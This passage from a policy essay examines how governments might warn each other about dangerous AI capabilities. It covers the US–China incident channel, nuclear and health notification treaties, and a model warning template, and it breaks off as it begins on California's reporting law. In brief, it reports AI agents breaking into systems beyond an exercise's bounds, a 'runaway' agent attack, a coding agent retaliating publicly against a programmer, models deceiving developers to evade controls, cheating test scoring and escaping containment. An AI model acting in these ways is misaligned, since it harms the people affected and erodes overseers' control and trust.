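# What national AI laws make developers report, and what a government would need in order to warn another state about a dangerous AI capability

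## Why one government would warn another about an AI capability

A capability warning is a message from one government to another that an AI model can now do something dangerous. A government can send one before anyone has used the capability to cause harm. In 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for alerts about AI incidents, and other governments signed declarations with similar aims. But governments rarely build the most capable models. Companies build them and run most of the tests, so officials rely largely on what developers tell them, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

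### Models, tests and thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any developer can currently build. To make one, a developer feeds very large amounts of text, code and images through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and adjusts them to improve the network's predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without asking the developer.

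Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For ordinary language models, it is roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers like this number because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and many laws use it to define which models they cover. But it does not measure what a model can do. Two models with equal training compute can differ considerably in ability, and better tools can make a finished model more capable without further training. An official who knows only a model's training compute knows that the model is large, but can at best guess whether it could break into a bank's computer systems.

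Someone has to test a model to find out what it can do. For cyberattack, testers can put the model inside a simulated company network and see how far it gets. Biological weapons are harder to test for because nobody can responsibly run the real experiment. Testers instead ask the model about laboratory technique, or run trials in which novices attempt a harmless procedure with and without its help. This work produces capability findings, which are test results or observations showing that a particular model can perform a particular dangerous task.

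A model's success on a test is stronger evidence about its abilities than a failure. A success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, though these may be easier than real ones (a simulated network often has no defenders watching). A model may fail only because the testers gave it poor instructions or stopped too soon. If it fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in four, by the usual 95 per cent statistical bound. A much lower rate could be enough for an attacker who can make a thousand attempts.

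A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, set by a developer or a government, at which a model counts as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A threshold might be, roughly, that a model gives serious help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological weapon. As safeguards, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, use a second program to screen its inputs and outputs, check who their customers are, and guard the weights against theft. Most of these safeguards restrict what users can get out of the model without removing the ability, so a foreign government would want test results with the safeguards on and with them off.

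An incident, by contrast, is something that has happened. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI disclosed this and reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. If OpenAI's testers had instead watched the model get into a replica of the site in their own laboratory, they would have learned much the same thing about the model, but there would have been no incident to report.

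### What the receiving state could do

If a government hears early that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations, it can press the software's makers to look for the flaws, tell operators to install patches they have put off, and take exposed machines off the internet. If the danger is biological, it can ask companies that make DNA to order to screen orders and customers more strictly. It can also tell public health laboratories what to look for and check its stocks of drugs and vaccines.

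Defences take time to prepare, which is the main reason a warning loses value once harm has occurred. To be ready before the first serious misuse, each defence needs a different amount of notice. Three weeks may be enough to patch most of a country's office computers, but it is not enough for industrial equipment that operators can stop only once a year, and it is far too short to develop a vaccine. A warning that arrives after an attack gives the first victim no time to prepare. It can still help countries that the attacker has not reached yet, but by then the victim's own investigators will have worked out some of its contents.

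Waiting for an incident also wastes the chance to warn other governments about models that don't yet have the capability. Competing developers have tended to match a leading model's abilities within months, and some of them publish their weights. So a finding about one closely guarded model is also evidence of what less guarded ones will soon be able to do, and it is most useful while only the first model has the capability.

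A warning can also keep an accident from looking like an attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche argued that Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents call for an alert or how the receiver should respond, and that one of them could therefore misread a technical event as hostile. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out long chains of actions on its own) that broke into a Chinese network from American servers would leave traces much like those of an American intelligence operation. Even a message sent after the event would help a lot if it arrived within hours. An earlier warning about the capability would make that message more believable, since the receiver would already know that the model was prone to this. But the receiver might also suspect that the earlier warning was an alibi prepared in advance, and probably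 only details it could check for itself would settle the matter.

A government would warn another about a dangerous AI capability partly because criminals and terrorists operate across borders. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that, during a summit in Beijing in May, the US and Chinese governments were discussing a protocol to keep such groups from exploiting the most powerful models. The sender also benefits if the other government shares warnings in return, and it has an interest in avoiding retaliation for something a company's software did by mistake.

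There is a reasonable case against warning a rival, because a warning reveals that a certain ability is within reach, and perhaps which company has reached it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the main American voice on these talks, said in November that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who thinks that way will not want to share much. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That seems a sensible start, but a warning limited to such information could easily be too vague to act on.

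### The US–China channel

The American proposal became public on 20 September 2026, after talks in New York between Bessent and the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He then told CNBC that he wanted protocols to give the two sides a common view of the main risks, and he named runaway agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also brought up a recent attack by out-of-control agents on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, and held OpenAI's management responsible for it. Lim and Kok (2026) wrote in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room for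 cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the rivalry and the accusations of AI theft.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the channel in Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical official texts. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Both texts also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, which will next meet "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Because both texts describe the channel as one for incidents, it is not clear that it covers a dangerous test result when nobody has been hurt and no system has been breached.

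Officials have added little since. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement as light on details. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported that on 28 September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue and insisted on a central role for the United Nations in governing AI. Ten days later, a journalist asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese authorities but did not name them, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

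Bessent gave the fullest description on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The article adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. According to EconoTimes' report of the speech, each government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving *its own* models. Washington would therefore report on American companies and Beijing on Chinese ones.

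Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent reported an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement, but he doesn't mention the incident channel in the interview as AsiaOne carried it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but doesn't describe them, and it is thin evidence because it is an aggregator's summary. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how even the military understanding would work. It is unclear from public reports whether the dialogue held its own session in November. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

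The gaps are therefore much the same as in September, when Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to pass on. The governments have not publicly defined a serious incident, said whether a capability finding could count as one, or listed what a message should contain, such as the model's name or the evidence behind the claim. "Swiftly" is not defined in hours. EconoTimes found no information on who would staff the channel or what the receiver should do after an alert. The Treasury has done most of the talking on the American side, but that does not mean it would receive the alerts.

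### The wider declarations

Other governments have come closer, at least on paper, to warning each other before harm occurs. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body whose tasks would include bringing states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Under that last proposal, states could meet about a capability before it caused an incident. But the body does not exist, and the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the call.

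Three of those absentees, the United Kingdom, France and Japan, did sign the Paris declaration of 9 November. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and signatories. The list of states has grown from six in The Next Web's report on the signing to nine on the Dutch page, dated 10 November. The Next Web reported ten companies, and the Dutch page lists nine. The other states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Sierra Leone, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are still not on the list.

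The declaration's signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents "and other material precursor signals of serious harm" between governments, between companies, and between the two. A capability finding could naturally count as a precursor signal because it comes before the harm. The signatories also recognize the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they do not define a signal or set a deadline. The passage does not name biological incidents, although the declaration covers biological misuse elsewhere, under evaluation. The signatories agree to publish the *non-sensitive* findings of their evaluations in a standard format, but most findings that would justify a warning are sensitive.

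Pressure for something firmer continued after Paris. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

Even if diplomats settled all of these open points, including the telephone numbers, the sending government might still have little to send. An official in Washington alerting Beijing, or in Paris alerting Tokyo, would start from whatever the developer had already reported at home. That might be a figure for training compute and a published safety policy, an incident report, or the test result itself.

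## What the warning has to say

Governments have already agreed on what urgent warnings about reactor accidents, disease outbreaks and missile launches should contain. Much of what they agreed also applies to AI. Where it doesn't, the reason is usually that an AI warning needs something the older ones could do without.

### Nuclear accidents

In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents. It has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Under Article 1, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the duty to warn applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and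 the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's safety. A government may therefore have to warn other states before anything has leaked. The duty also covers accidents at privately run plants, and a duty to warn about AI would have to cover private companies too.

The sender must first tell the states at risk "forthwith" that there has been an accident, what kind, when and where. It must then "promptly" send whichever Article 5 details it has at the time, and add to them as the emergency develops. Recipients can ask follow-up questions, and every government keeps a contact point open at all hours. Article 5 lists eight items, and most have some equivalent for an AI capability.

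| Article 5 item | Nearest equivalent for an AI capability |
|---|---|
| (a) Time, exact location and nature of the accident | Date of the test and the task the model performed; no location |
| (b) Facility or activity involved | The model, its version and its developer |
| (c) Assumed or established cause, and likely development | New training or better tools; when more people may get access |
| (d) Nature, form, quantity and height of the release | No real equivalent; the success rate in testing comes closest |
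| (e) Current and forecast weather and water conditions | Who can use the model, and who could obtain its weights |
| (f) Results of environmental monitoring | Any signs of misuse outside the laboratory |
| (g) Protective measures taken or planned off the site | Mitigation status |
| (h) Predicted behaviour of the release over time | Expected gains from better tools or more computing |

Location and release fit AI worst. A copy of a model's weights runs equally well in Virginia or Shenzhen, and a capability has no plume to track. A model also keeps its abilities for as long as somebody keeps the weights, whereas a reactor fire burns out.

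An AI warning needs a separate entry for how sure the sender is, because a government that hears about an unreleased model usually can't test it and has to judge the claim on the evidence in the warning. The Convention has no such entry, and the closest it comes is to let the cause be "assumed or established". It works without one because a reactor's neighbours can measure fallout with their own instruments, as Swedish technicians did in 1986 before Moscow had announced anything.

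### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which bind members of the World Health Organization (WHO), deal with a danger that can be serious while the number of victims is still zero. Under Annex 2, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), officials ask four questions about an event:

1. Is its public health impact serious?
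2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If two of the answers are "yes", the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment. Under Annex 1, countries should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a government can take three days to notify WHO and still meet both limits. Governments must always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza, without going through the questions.

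After the first notice, Article 6 requires the government to keep sending the information it has, including, where possible, case definitions, laboratory results, the source and type of the risk, the numbers of cases and deaths, the conditions affecting spread, and the health measures in use. A case definition is the agreed test for counting a patient as a case. An AI warning needs a similar test for whether a system has a capability, since two governments that mean different things by "can carry out a cyberattack" will misunderstand each other.

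Under Annex 2's guidance, an event can also be a significant risk "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified". That comes close to describing a dangerous AI model that nobody has misused. The four questions are harder to adapt to AI. Officials could ask how much damage the capability would do and whether it came as a surprise. But the answer on international spread would nearly always be yes, because anyone abroad with an internet connection and an account can use most models once they are on sale. Only one other yes would then be needed to meet the two-yes rule, and the channel might get too many warnings. A better question would probably be whether anyone outside the developer is likely to have the capability within, say, six months.

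Two other provisions make it easier for governments to report early. Under Article 8, a government that lacks the information to answer the four questions "should" still keep WHO advised and consult it (before the 2024 amendments, the word was "may"). Under Article 11, WHO generally keeps such reports from other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or met one of a few similar conditions. A channel between Washington and Beijing has no intermediary like WHO, so an early, doubtful report would go straight to the rival, which is a reason to expect fewer such reports.

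### Messages with fixed fields

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, an office in the US State Department, has kept a direct line to Moscow since 1988. Its officers work around the clock in three shifts, and at least one qualified in Russian is always on duty, according to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. Each kind of information that a treaty requires has a format with agreed wording, so nobody has to write a message from scratch, and a computer can sometimes translate it.

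The U.S. Department of Defense publishes the message formats for New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Each message has a serial number, a line for references to earlier messages, numbered contents and a space for remarks. The sender must fill in every field unless the format marks it "If Applicable", and the receiver can send a formal query if something is unclear. To announce a missile launch, the sender gives the planned date, the launch area, where the warheads will come down, whether there will be more than one launch, and sometimes radio frequencies. These details help the other side recognise that the launch is a test.

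The format for announcing a *new kind* of strategic weapon is much less detailed, with one line for questions about the weapon's emergence and one for clarifications. The negotiators presumably couldn't list the features of something that didn't exist yet. AI capabilities will raise the same problem, so a template needs set fields for dangers that both sides already understand and some free space for the rest.

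A message can be very short if both sides share its terms. On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the normal military links with Russia just as American forces were going to a higher state of alert. The US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center told Moscow that the United States had moved to DEFCON 3 and added, as TIME quotes it, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations". Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had ordered the message, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. Washington didn't have to explain DEFCON 3 because the Russian military knew the American alert levels. Washington and Beijing have no comparable shared scale for AI capabilities.

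States may stop sending notifications even when the format is good. Russia stopped all its New START notifications on 28 February 2023, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The United States then withheld its own, as NTI's *New START Treaty* records. A much narrower 1988 agreement, which requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches, has lasted better. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* calls it a model of how technical risk reduction can survive extreme political tension. This is only one comparison, but it favours a warning with few fields.

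The nuclear centres pass on what a state has done with its own weapons, so the sender already has the facts. An AI channel will also lack this advantage. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, argues that copying the centres for AI is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies, because frontier research takes place in the private sector. Al-Sayed does see a benefit in short, formatted messages, which could force governments to start thinking about the technical and organisational questions. That seems right, since an official who can't fill in a field at least learns what information the government is missing.

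### Proposals for AI

The most careful attempt to say when one country should alert others about AI comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They compared AI laws with reporting rules in health, finance, aviation and other fields, collected 27 possible considerations, and reduced them to eight criteria that an official works through in order:

1. Causation: did AI contribute to the incident, and how sure is that?
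2. Scope: do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Pattern: does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that officials should judge them together?
5. Harm: what kind is it, and does it reach the top two levels of a five-level scale?
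6. Spread: does containing it take international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that others share?

Each incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should receive information or help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Under the third criterion, an incident goes in the "escalate" group even if nobody has confirmed any harm. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the WHO's list of diseases that governments must always report.

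They tested the criteria on ten incidents, as in a tabletop exercise. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change. Five incidents would have been escalated: a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, a flood of sexual deepfakes from xAI's Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two others would have led to alerts: an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work. The other three did not meet the criteria for either: an alleged ricin plot in India, Israeli military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the authorities about a user who later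 carried out a school shooting.

The exercise is better at finding gaps in the criteria than at showing how often they give the right answer. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged them, with no independent list of correct answers, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. Some of the gaps are still convincing. For example, the deepfakes and the psychological harm qualified for escalation only because the fourth criterion let the team add up many small harms, and neither reached the fourth level of severity in any one category.

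From this, Gomez and colleagues draw four criticisms of existing rules, mainly the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier developers:

- Most triggers require harm to have happened already, even for dangers such as stolen weights, where the developer would see the theft but not what the thief did next. They found only one trigger in SB 53 that works without confirmed harm, for a model that deceives its developer to get round controls.
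- The rules judge incidents one at a time.
- Some thresholds are hard to apply in practice. The EU's test of whether an incident infringes fundamental rights gives a developer nothing it can easily measure, while SB 53's figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, miss a good deal of real harm.
- The rules look for separate events and so overlook harm that is continuous.

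The first criticism matters most for capability warnings, but the framework only partly answers it. All ten cases were real or alleged events in the world. Gomez and colleagues note that developers' own tests may reveal a danger before release, but they raise the question of escalation when someone observes the danger in actual use. A laboratory result showing that a model can help make a weapon therefore has no clear place among the eight criteria. Their reasons for acting before harm still apply to such a result: there is little time to intervene, the damage could be severe and permanent, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend working out who can observe each stage of an incident. For a capability finding, the first stage happens entirely inside the developer's or a tester's laboratory.

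The criteria excluded the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. That requirement may be sensible for calling an international meeting, but it is too strict for a warning, because a foreign government might want to hear about a doubtful case as long as it is told that the case is doubtful.

Proposals for a US–China channel cover how to run it in more detail than what the messages should contain. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) drew on the pattern of Cold War agreements and suggested that the two countries might notify each other of major training runs. That would give plenty of notice, but nobody knows before training what the model will be able to do.

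*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, proposes limiting the channel to factual, technical information about incidents and excluding attribution, intelligence and arguments about AI policy. The channel would be voluntary and in civilian hands, with the State Department and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, as one possible American host. Both sides would use it routinely so that it works in an emergency. The existing defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too slow for a runaway agent. But the paper defines an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response, so a finding in a closed laboratory would probably not qualify. For a message template, it points to existing schemes for recording AI incidents and harms, which aren't designed for test results either.

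Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing forum modeled on the two countries' talks about safety at sea. The countries would use it to develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents. The definitions may be the most valuable part, because they could let AI messages use terms both sides already understand, as the 2001 message did with "DEFCON 3".

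A one-page memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, proposes that within 48 hours of an incident, a government send a model card (a developer's standard description of a model), the nature of the failure, whether it has been contained, a summary of the impact, and follow-up measures. That is a decent start for an incident report, but the thresholds look far too low for a channel between governments. A loss of just over $200,000 would trigger a message, which is one five-thousandth of the figure in SB 53. All the triggers also require harm or disruption, and the report has no entry for how sure the sender is.

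### The capability field

A capability warning can take its form from the nuclear messages and much of its content from the health rules, but it has to begin with a capability finding. The finding has to identify the task, the conditions and the model.

The warning should describe the task specifically enough that a specialist in the receiving country could picture it and, ideally, reproduce it with another model. For example, it should say "takes over a company network of about 50 machines, starting from one employee's login" rather than "advanced cyber capability". If the model has crossed a capability threshold set by the sender's law or the developer's own policy, the warning should identify the threshold and quote its wording, because a government that doesn't have the document won't know what a name such as "Level 3" means.

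A warning should describe the conditions under which the model showed the capability, so that the recipient knows how much help the model had. At a minimum, it should cover whether safeguards were on or off, which tools the model could use, how much a person assisted, and how much time and money each attempt took. The cost can change how the recipient responds. If an attack takes $100,000 of computing, perhaps only states and large criminal groups will try it, but at $100 almost anyone could.

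The recipient needs to know the model's developer, version and date, because developers update models often and a finding about one version may not hold for the next. If the developer hasn't announced the model, the sender can use a reference code in the first message, as long as it uses the same code later.

### Confidence

Confidence covers two separate questions: whether the test result is reliable, and whether it means much outside the test.

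The first is partly arithmetic. Suppose that a model has a true success rate of *p* on some task and that testers run it *n* times independently. The chance that it succeeds every time is *p*ⁿ. If it does, the usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would make so perfect a record less than 5 per cent likely. The lowest value left satisfies *p*ⁿ = 0.05, so

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound for ten successes in ten runs is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74, so the result supports a success rate of at least about 74 per cent. The bound is only 5 per cent for one success in one run, 37 per cent for three in three, and 55 per cent for five in five. To reach a bound of 95 per cent, testers need 59 successes without a failure. Results that include failures need a longer version of the same calculation, which gives about 30 per cent for six successes in ten.

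The bound holds only if the runs are a fair sample, and testers can break that condition without meaning to. Ten runs against one simulated network measure how well the model does against that network. To measure how well it does against company networks in general, the testers would need many different networks. Testers can also bias the sample by reporting only their best results. Suppose a model's true success rate is 74 per cent on each of twenty tasks, and testers try every task ten times. There is about a 64 per cent chance of a perfect score on at least one task, and a warning that mentions only that task will make the model look better than it is. The warning should therefore give the number of tasks the testers tried and include the failures.

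A capability with a low success rate can still be a serious danger if an attacker can try many times. Three successes in ten trials support a true success rate of at least about 9 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who can make fifty independent attempts has about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts matter more for break-ins over the internet, where a failure may take almost no time or money, than for laboratory work, where each failure uses up weeks and materials.

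How well a test reflects real-world conditions is harder to quantify. A test network lacks defenders and may contain old flaws that most companies have fixed. A trial in which novices follow a harmless laboratory procedure leaves out the problems of obtaining a dangerous organism and keeping it alive. Tests can also understate the danger, because real attackers may have better tools or more patience than the testers. The sender should list the main known differences between the test and real conditions, and say whether each one probably makes the result overstate or understate the danger.

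The field should give at least the number of runs and successes, the number of other tasks tried, who did the testing, whether anyone independent has repeated the test, and the main differences from real conditions. The sender can add a grade such as "high" or "moderate", but it should grade the test result and its real-world relevance separately. A single grade would hide the common case in which the laboratory result is solid but its implications for an actual power station are unknown.

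A sender also needs to be allowed to report a capability it hasn't confirmed. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, British officials notify WHO of a listed disease within 24 hours of confirming it. If they strongly suspect a case, they may discuss it with WHO while they wait for laboratory results. An AI channel could likewise grade warnings as "confirmed" or "suspected". "Suspected" would suit a striking result that testers have seen once, while they check whether the model really did the task or found a way to cheat the scoring.

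### Affected domains and mitigation status

The affected domain field identifies what the capability could harm. It helps route the warning to the right office, since the official who receives it at night will rarely be the person who can act on it. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, suggests that the US–China dialogue could use the three broad categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories would help to organise an agenda, but they are too broad for a warning because "misuse by non-state actors" covers both bank robbery and the deliberate spread of plague.

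The field should at least name a domain, such as cyberattack, biological weapons or loss of human control, and the kind of target or route. A government that reads "Cyberattack: industrial controllers in water and power plants" knows whom to call. Some findings belong to more than one domain. For example, a model that is good at finding unknown software flaws can help criminals, and it might also use that skill to escape the system its developer runs it in. The sender should say which of these dangers it has tested and which it only infers.

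Mitigation status covers the safeguards, whether anyone has tested them, and who can use the model or obtain its weights. Access probably matters most. The recipient may have months to prepare if only sixty employees can use the model, but if millions of customers can, the risk depends mainly on how well the safeguards work. Once a developer has published the weights, the recipient should assume that attackers already have the capability.

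The safeguards field should give results with the safeguards switched on, in the same form as the original finding. "The developer has added safeguards" is not much use, and even if the model failed in all ten of ten runs, its true success rate could still be about one in four. This field goes out of date fastest, so the sender should date the entry and say what would change it, such as a planned release.

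### Secondary items

Several other items make a warning more useful, though a sender shouldn't hold up the first message to collect them.

The warning has to cover who else may have the capability or may get it soon. The sender can say whether it has tested other public models on the task and how long competitors have taken to catch up in the past. It should keep this separate from secret intelligence about the recipient's own companies. Mixing the two would turn the warning into an accusation and conflict with the limits that Elmgren and Koh propose.

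The warning also needs to include what the sender wants the recipient to do. PAHO's *Risk assessment*, from WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists five possible outcomes of assessing a disease event: discard it, monitor it, offer technical help, spread the information so that others can prepare, or escalate. An AI warning could use a similar short list. A recipient that has to guess whether the sender means "for information" or "please ask your water companies to act within 30 days" may overreact or do nothing.

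The message also needs a serial number, references to earlier messages, a technical contact, the date of the next update, and instructions on who may see it. The 1986 Convention lets recipients freely use the information they receive unless the sender provides it in confidence, which would probably be normal for AI warnings.

The Convention's two steps would suit all of this. A first notice could give the model, the task, the affected domain and a contact, with a grade of "suspected". The run counts, safeguard tests and other details could follow later.

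### An invented warning, badly and well written

Suppose that a fictional company, Oakmere, finds that its unreleased model, Tern 4, can break into a water utility. Its government might send another government this:

> A company under our jurisdiction has trained an advanced AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Testing has identified significant cyber capabilities. The company has published a safety framework and put appropriate safeguards in place. No incident has occurred. We recommend increased vigilance.

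Every sentence could be true, and the recipient could do almost nothing with it. It can't tell whether the danger is to banks or to dams, whether the model is on sale, or whether "significant" means one lucky success. A suspicious reader might also wonder whether the real purpose was to advertise the company's lead. Here is a better version:

> **1. Reference.** This is message 004, the first on this model. Its status is confirmed.  
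> **2. Capability.** With its safeguards off, Oakmere's model Tern 4 (version of 2 March) started from one office worker's login and took control of the pumps in a test copy of a water utility's network. No person helped after the first instruction. Each run took less than six hours and cost about $300.  
> **3. Confidence.** Oakmere recorded 10 successes in 10 runs on this network, and 0 in 10 on each of two others. A government laboratory repeated the successful test and recorded 5 successes in 5 runs. No defenders were watching the networks. We have high confidence in the test result and moderate confidence that the model could do this to a working utility.  
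> **4. Affected domain.** The risk is a cyberattack on water and wastewater plants whose pump controls are reachable from the office network.  
> **5. Mitigation status, 4 March.** The model has not been released and will not be before 1 June. About 60 employees have access. With safeguards on, it succeeded in 0 of 10 runs. There is no sign that anyone has copied the weights.  
> **6. Others.** No public model tested so far can do this, but one may be able to within six months.  
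> **7. Request.** We request that, within 30 days, you ask utilities to separate pump controls from office networks. We also request that you not publish the model's name.  
> **8. Contact and update.** Details of the technical contact are attached. We will send the next update on 18 March, or sooner if access changes.

This warning fits on less than a page, and a water regulator could act on it that day. The recipient can also check the sender's judgement. The developer's ten successes support a success rate of at least 74 per cent on that one network, but the developer tried three networks, so a sceptic might suspect that the result on this one was luck. The laboratory's five runs largely answer that doubt, because the laboratory repeated a test that someone else had already singled out. Those five runs alone support a rate of at least 55 per cent. The two networks where the attempts failed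 are also useful, since a defender will want to know what was different about them, and the recipient should probably ask about that first.

### Would the warning teach the recipient to build it?

A message this precise need not give a rival much help in building the same capability, because a builder and a defender need largely different information. To reproduce Tern 4's skill, a competitor would want to know what data Oakmere used, which exercises it trained the model on and how it scored them, and what software it wrapped around the model to keep it working for six hours. The model's weights would be even more useful. A water regulator has no use for any of this. It needs to know what kind of plant is at risk, how cheap and fast the attack is, and how long it has to prepare. Similarly, a missile launch notice gives the date and the areas concerned without explaining how to build the missile.

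Some details that help a defender could also help competitors, spies or attackers. An exact figure in the conditions field, such as "six hours and $300", helps a competitor's engineers a little by giving them a target, and a range would be nearly as useful to the defender. Naming an unreleased model tells spies which weights are worth stealing, so the sender has good reason to start with a reference code. If the model used an unknown flaw in a particular pump controller, an attacker could use that information as readily as a defender. The sender can report the flaw to the controller's manufacturer and name only the type of equipment in the warning. A hostile recipient might still attack plants in other countries that use that type of equipment before they have fixed the weakness, so the sender might want to warn its own utilities and its allies first.

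Biology is harder to warn about because a health ministry and someone planning an attack would both like to know which organism the model can help with and at what stage. If the organism is already on governments' control lists, naming it gives an attacker little help. If the model has found a new route to something dangerous, the sender has to leave the route out and describe only the point at which a defender might catch an attempt to use it, such as an order for synthetic DNA. The recipient then has to take more on trust, so the sender has to give more detail in the confidence field about who did the testing and who checked it.

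Any warning reveals that the capability exists, however it is worded, and that alone may persuade a competitor to put more money into developing it. How much the sender loses depends on how long the secret would have lasted. If rivals usually catch up within months and the developer is about to announce the model anyway, a confidential warning reveals the capability only a few weeks early. The sender loses more when the developer has no plans to release the model and nobody outside suspects what it can do, but the recipient then also has more time to prepare.

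## What California, New York and Illinois collect

To send the Tern 4 warning, a government would first need Oakmere to tell it about the test. Three American states have passed laws that make the largest AI developers report to a state agency. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws work as a national standard in practice because the developers of the most advanced models operate nationwide, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording, so most gaps in California's law are also in the other two.

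### Who has to report in California

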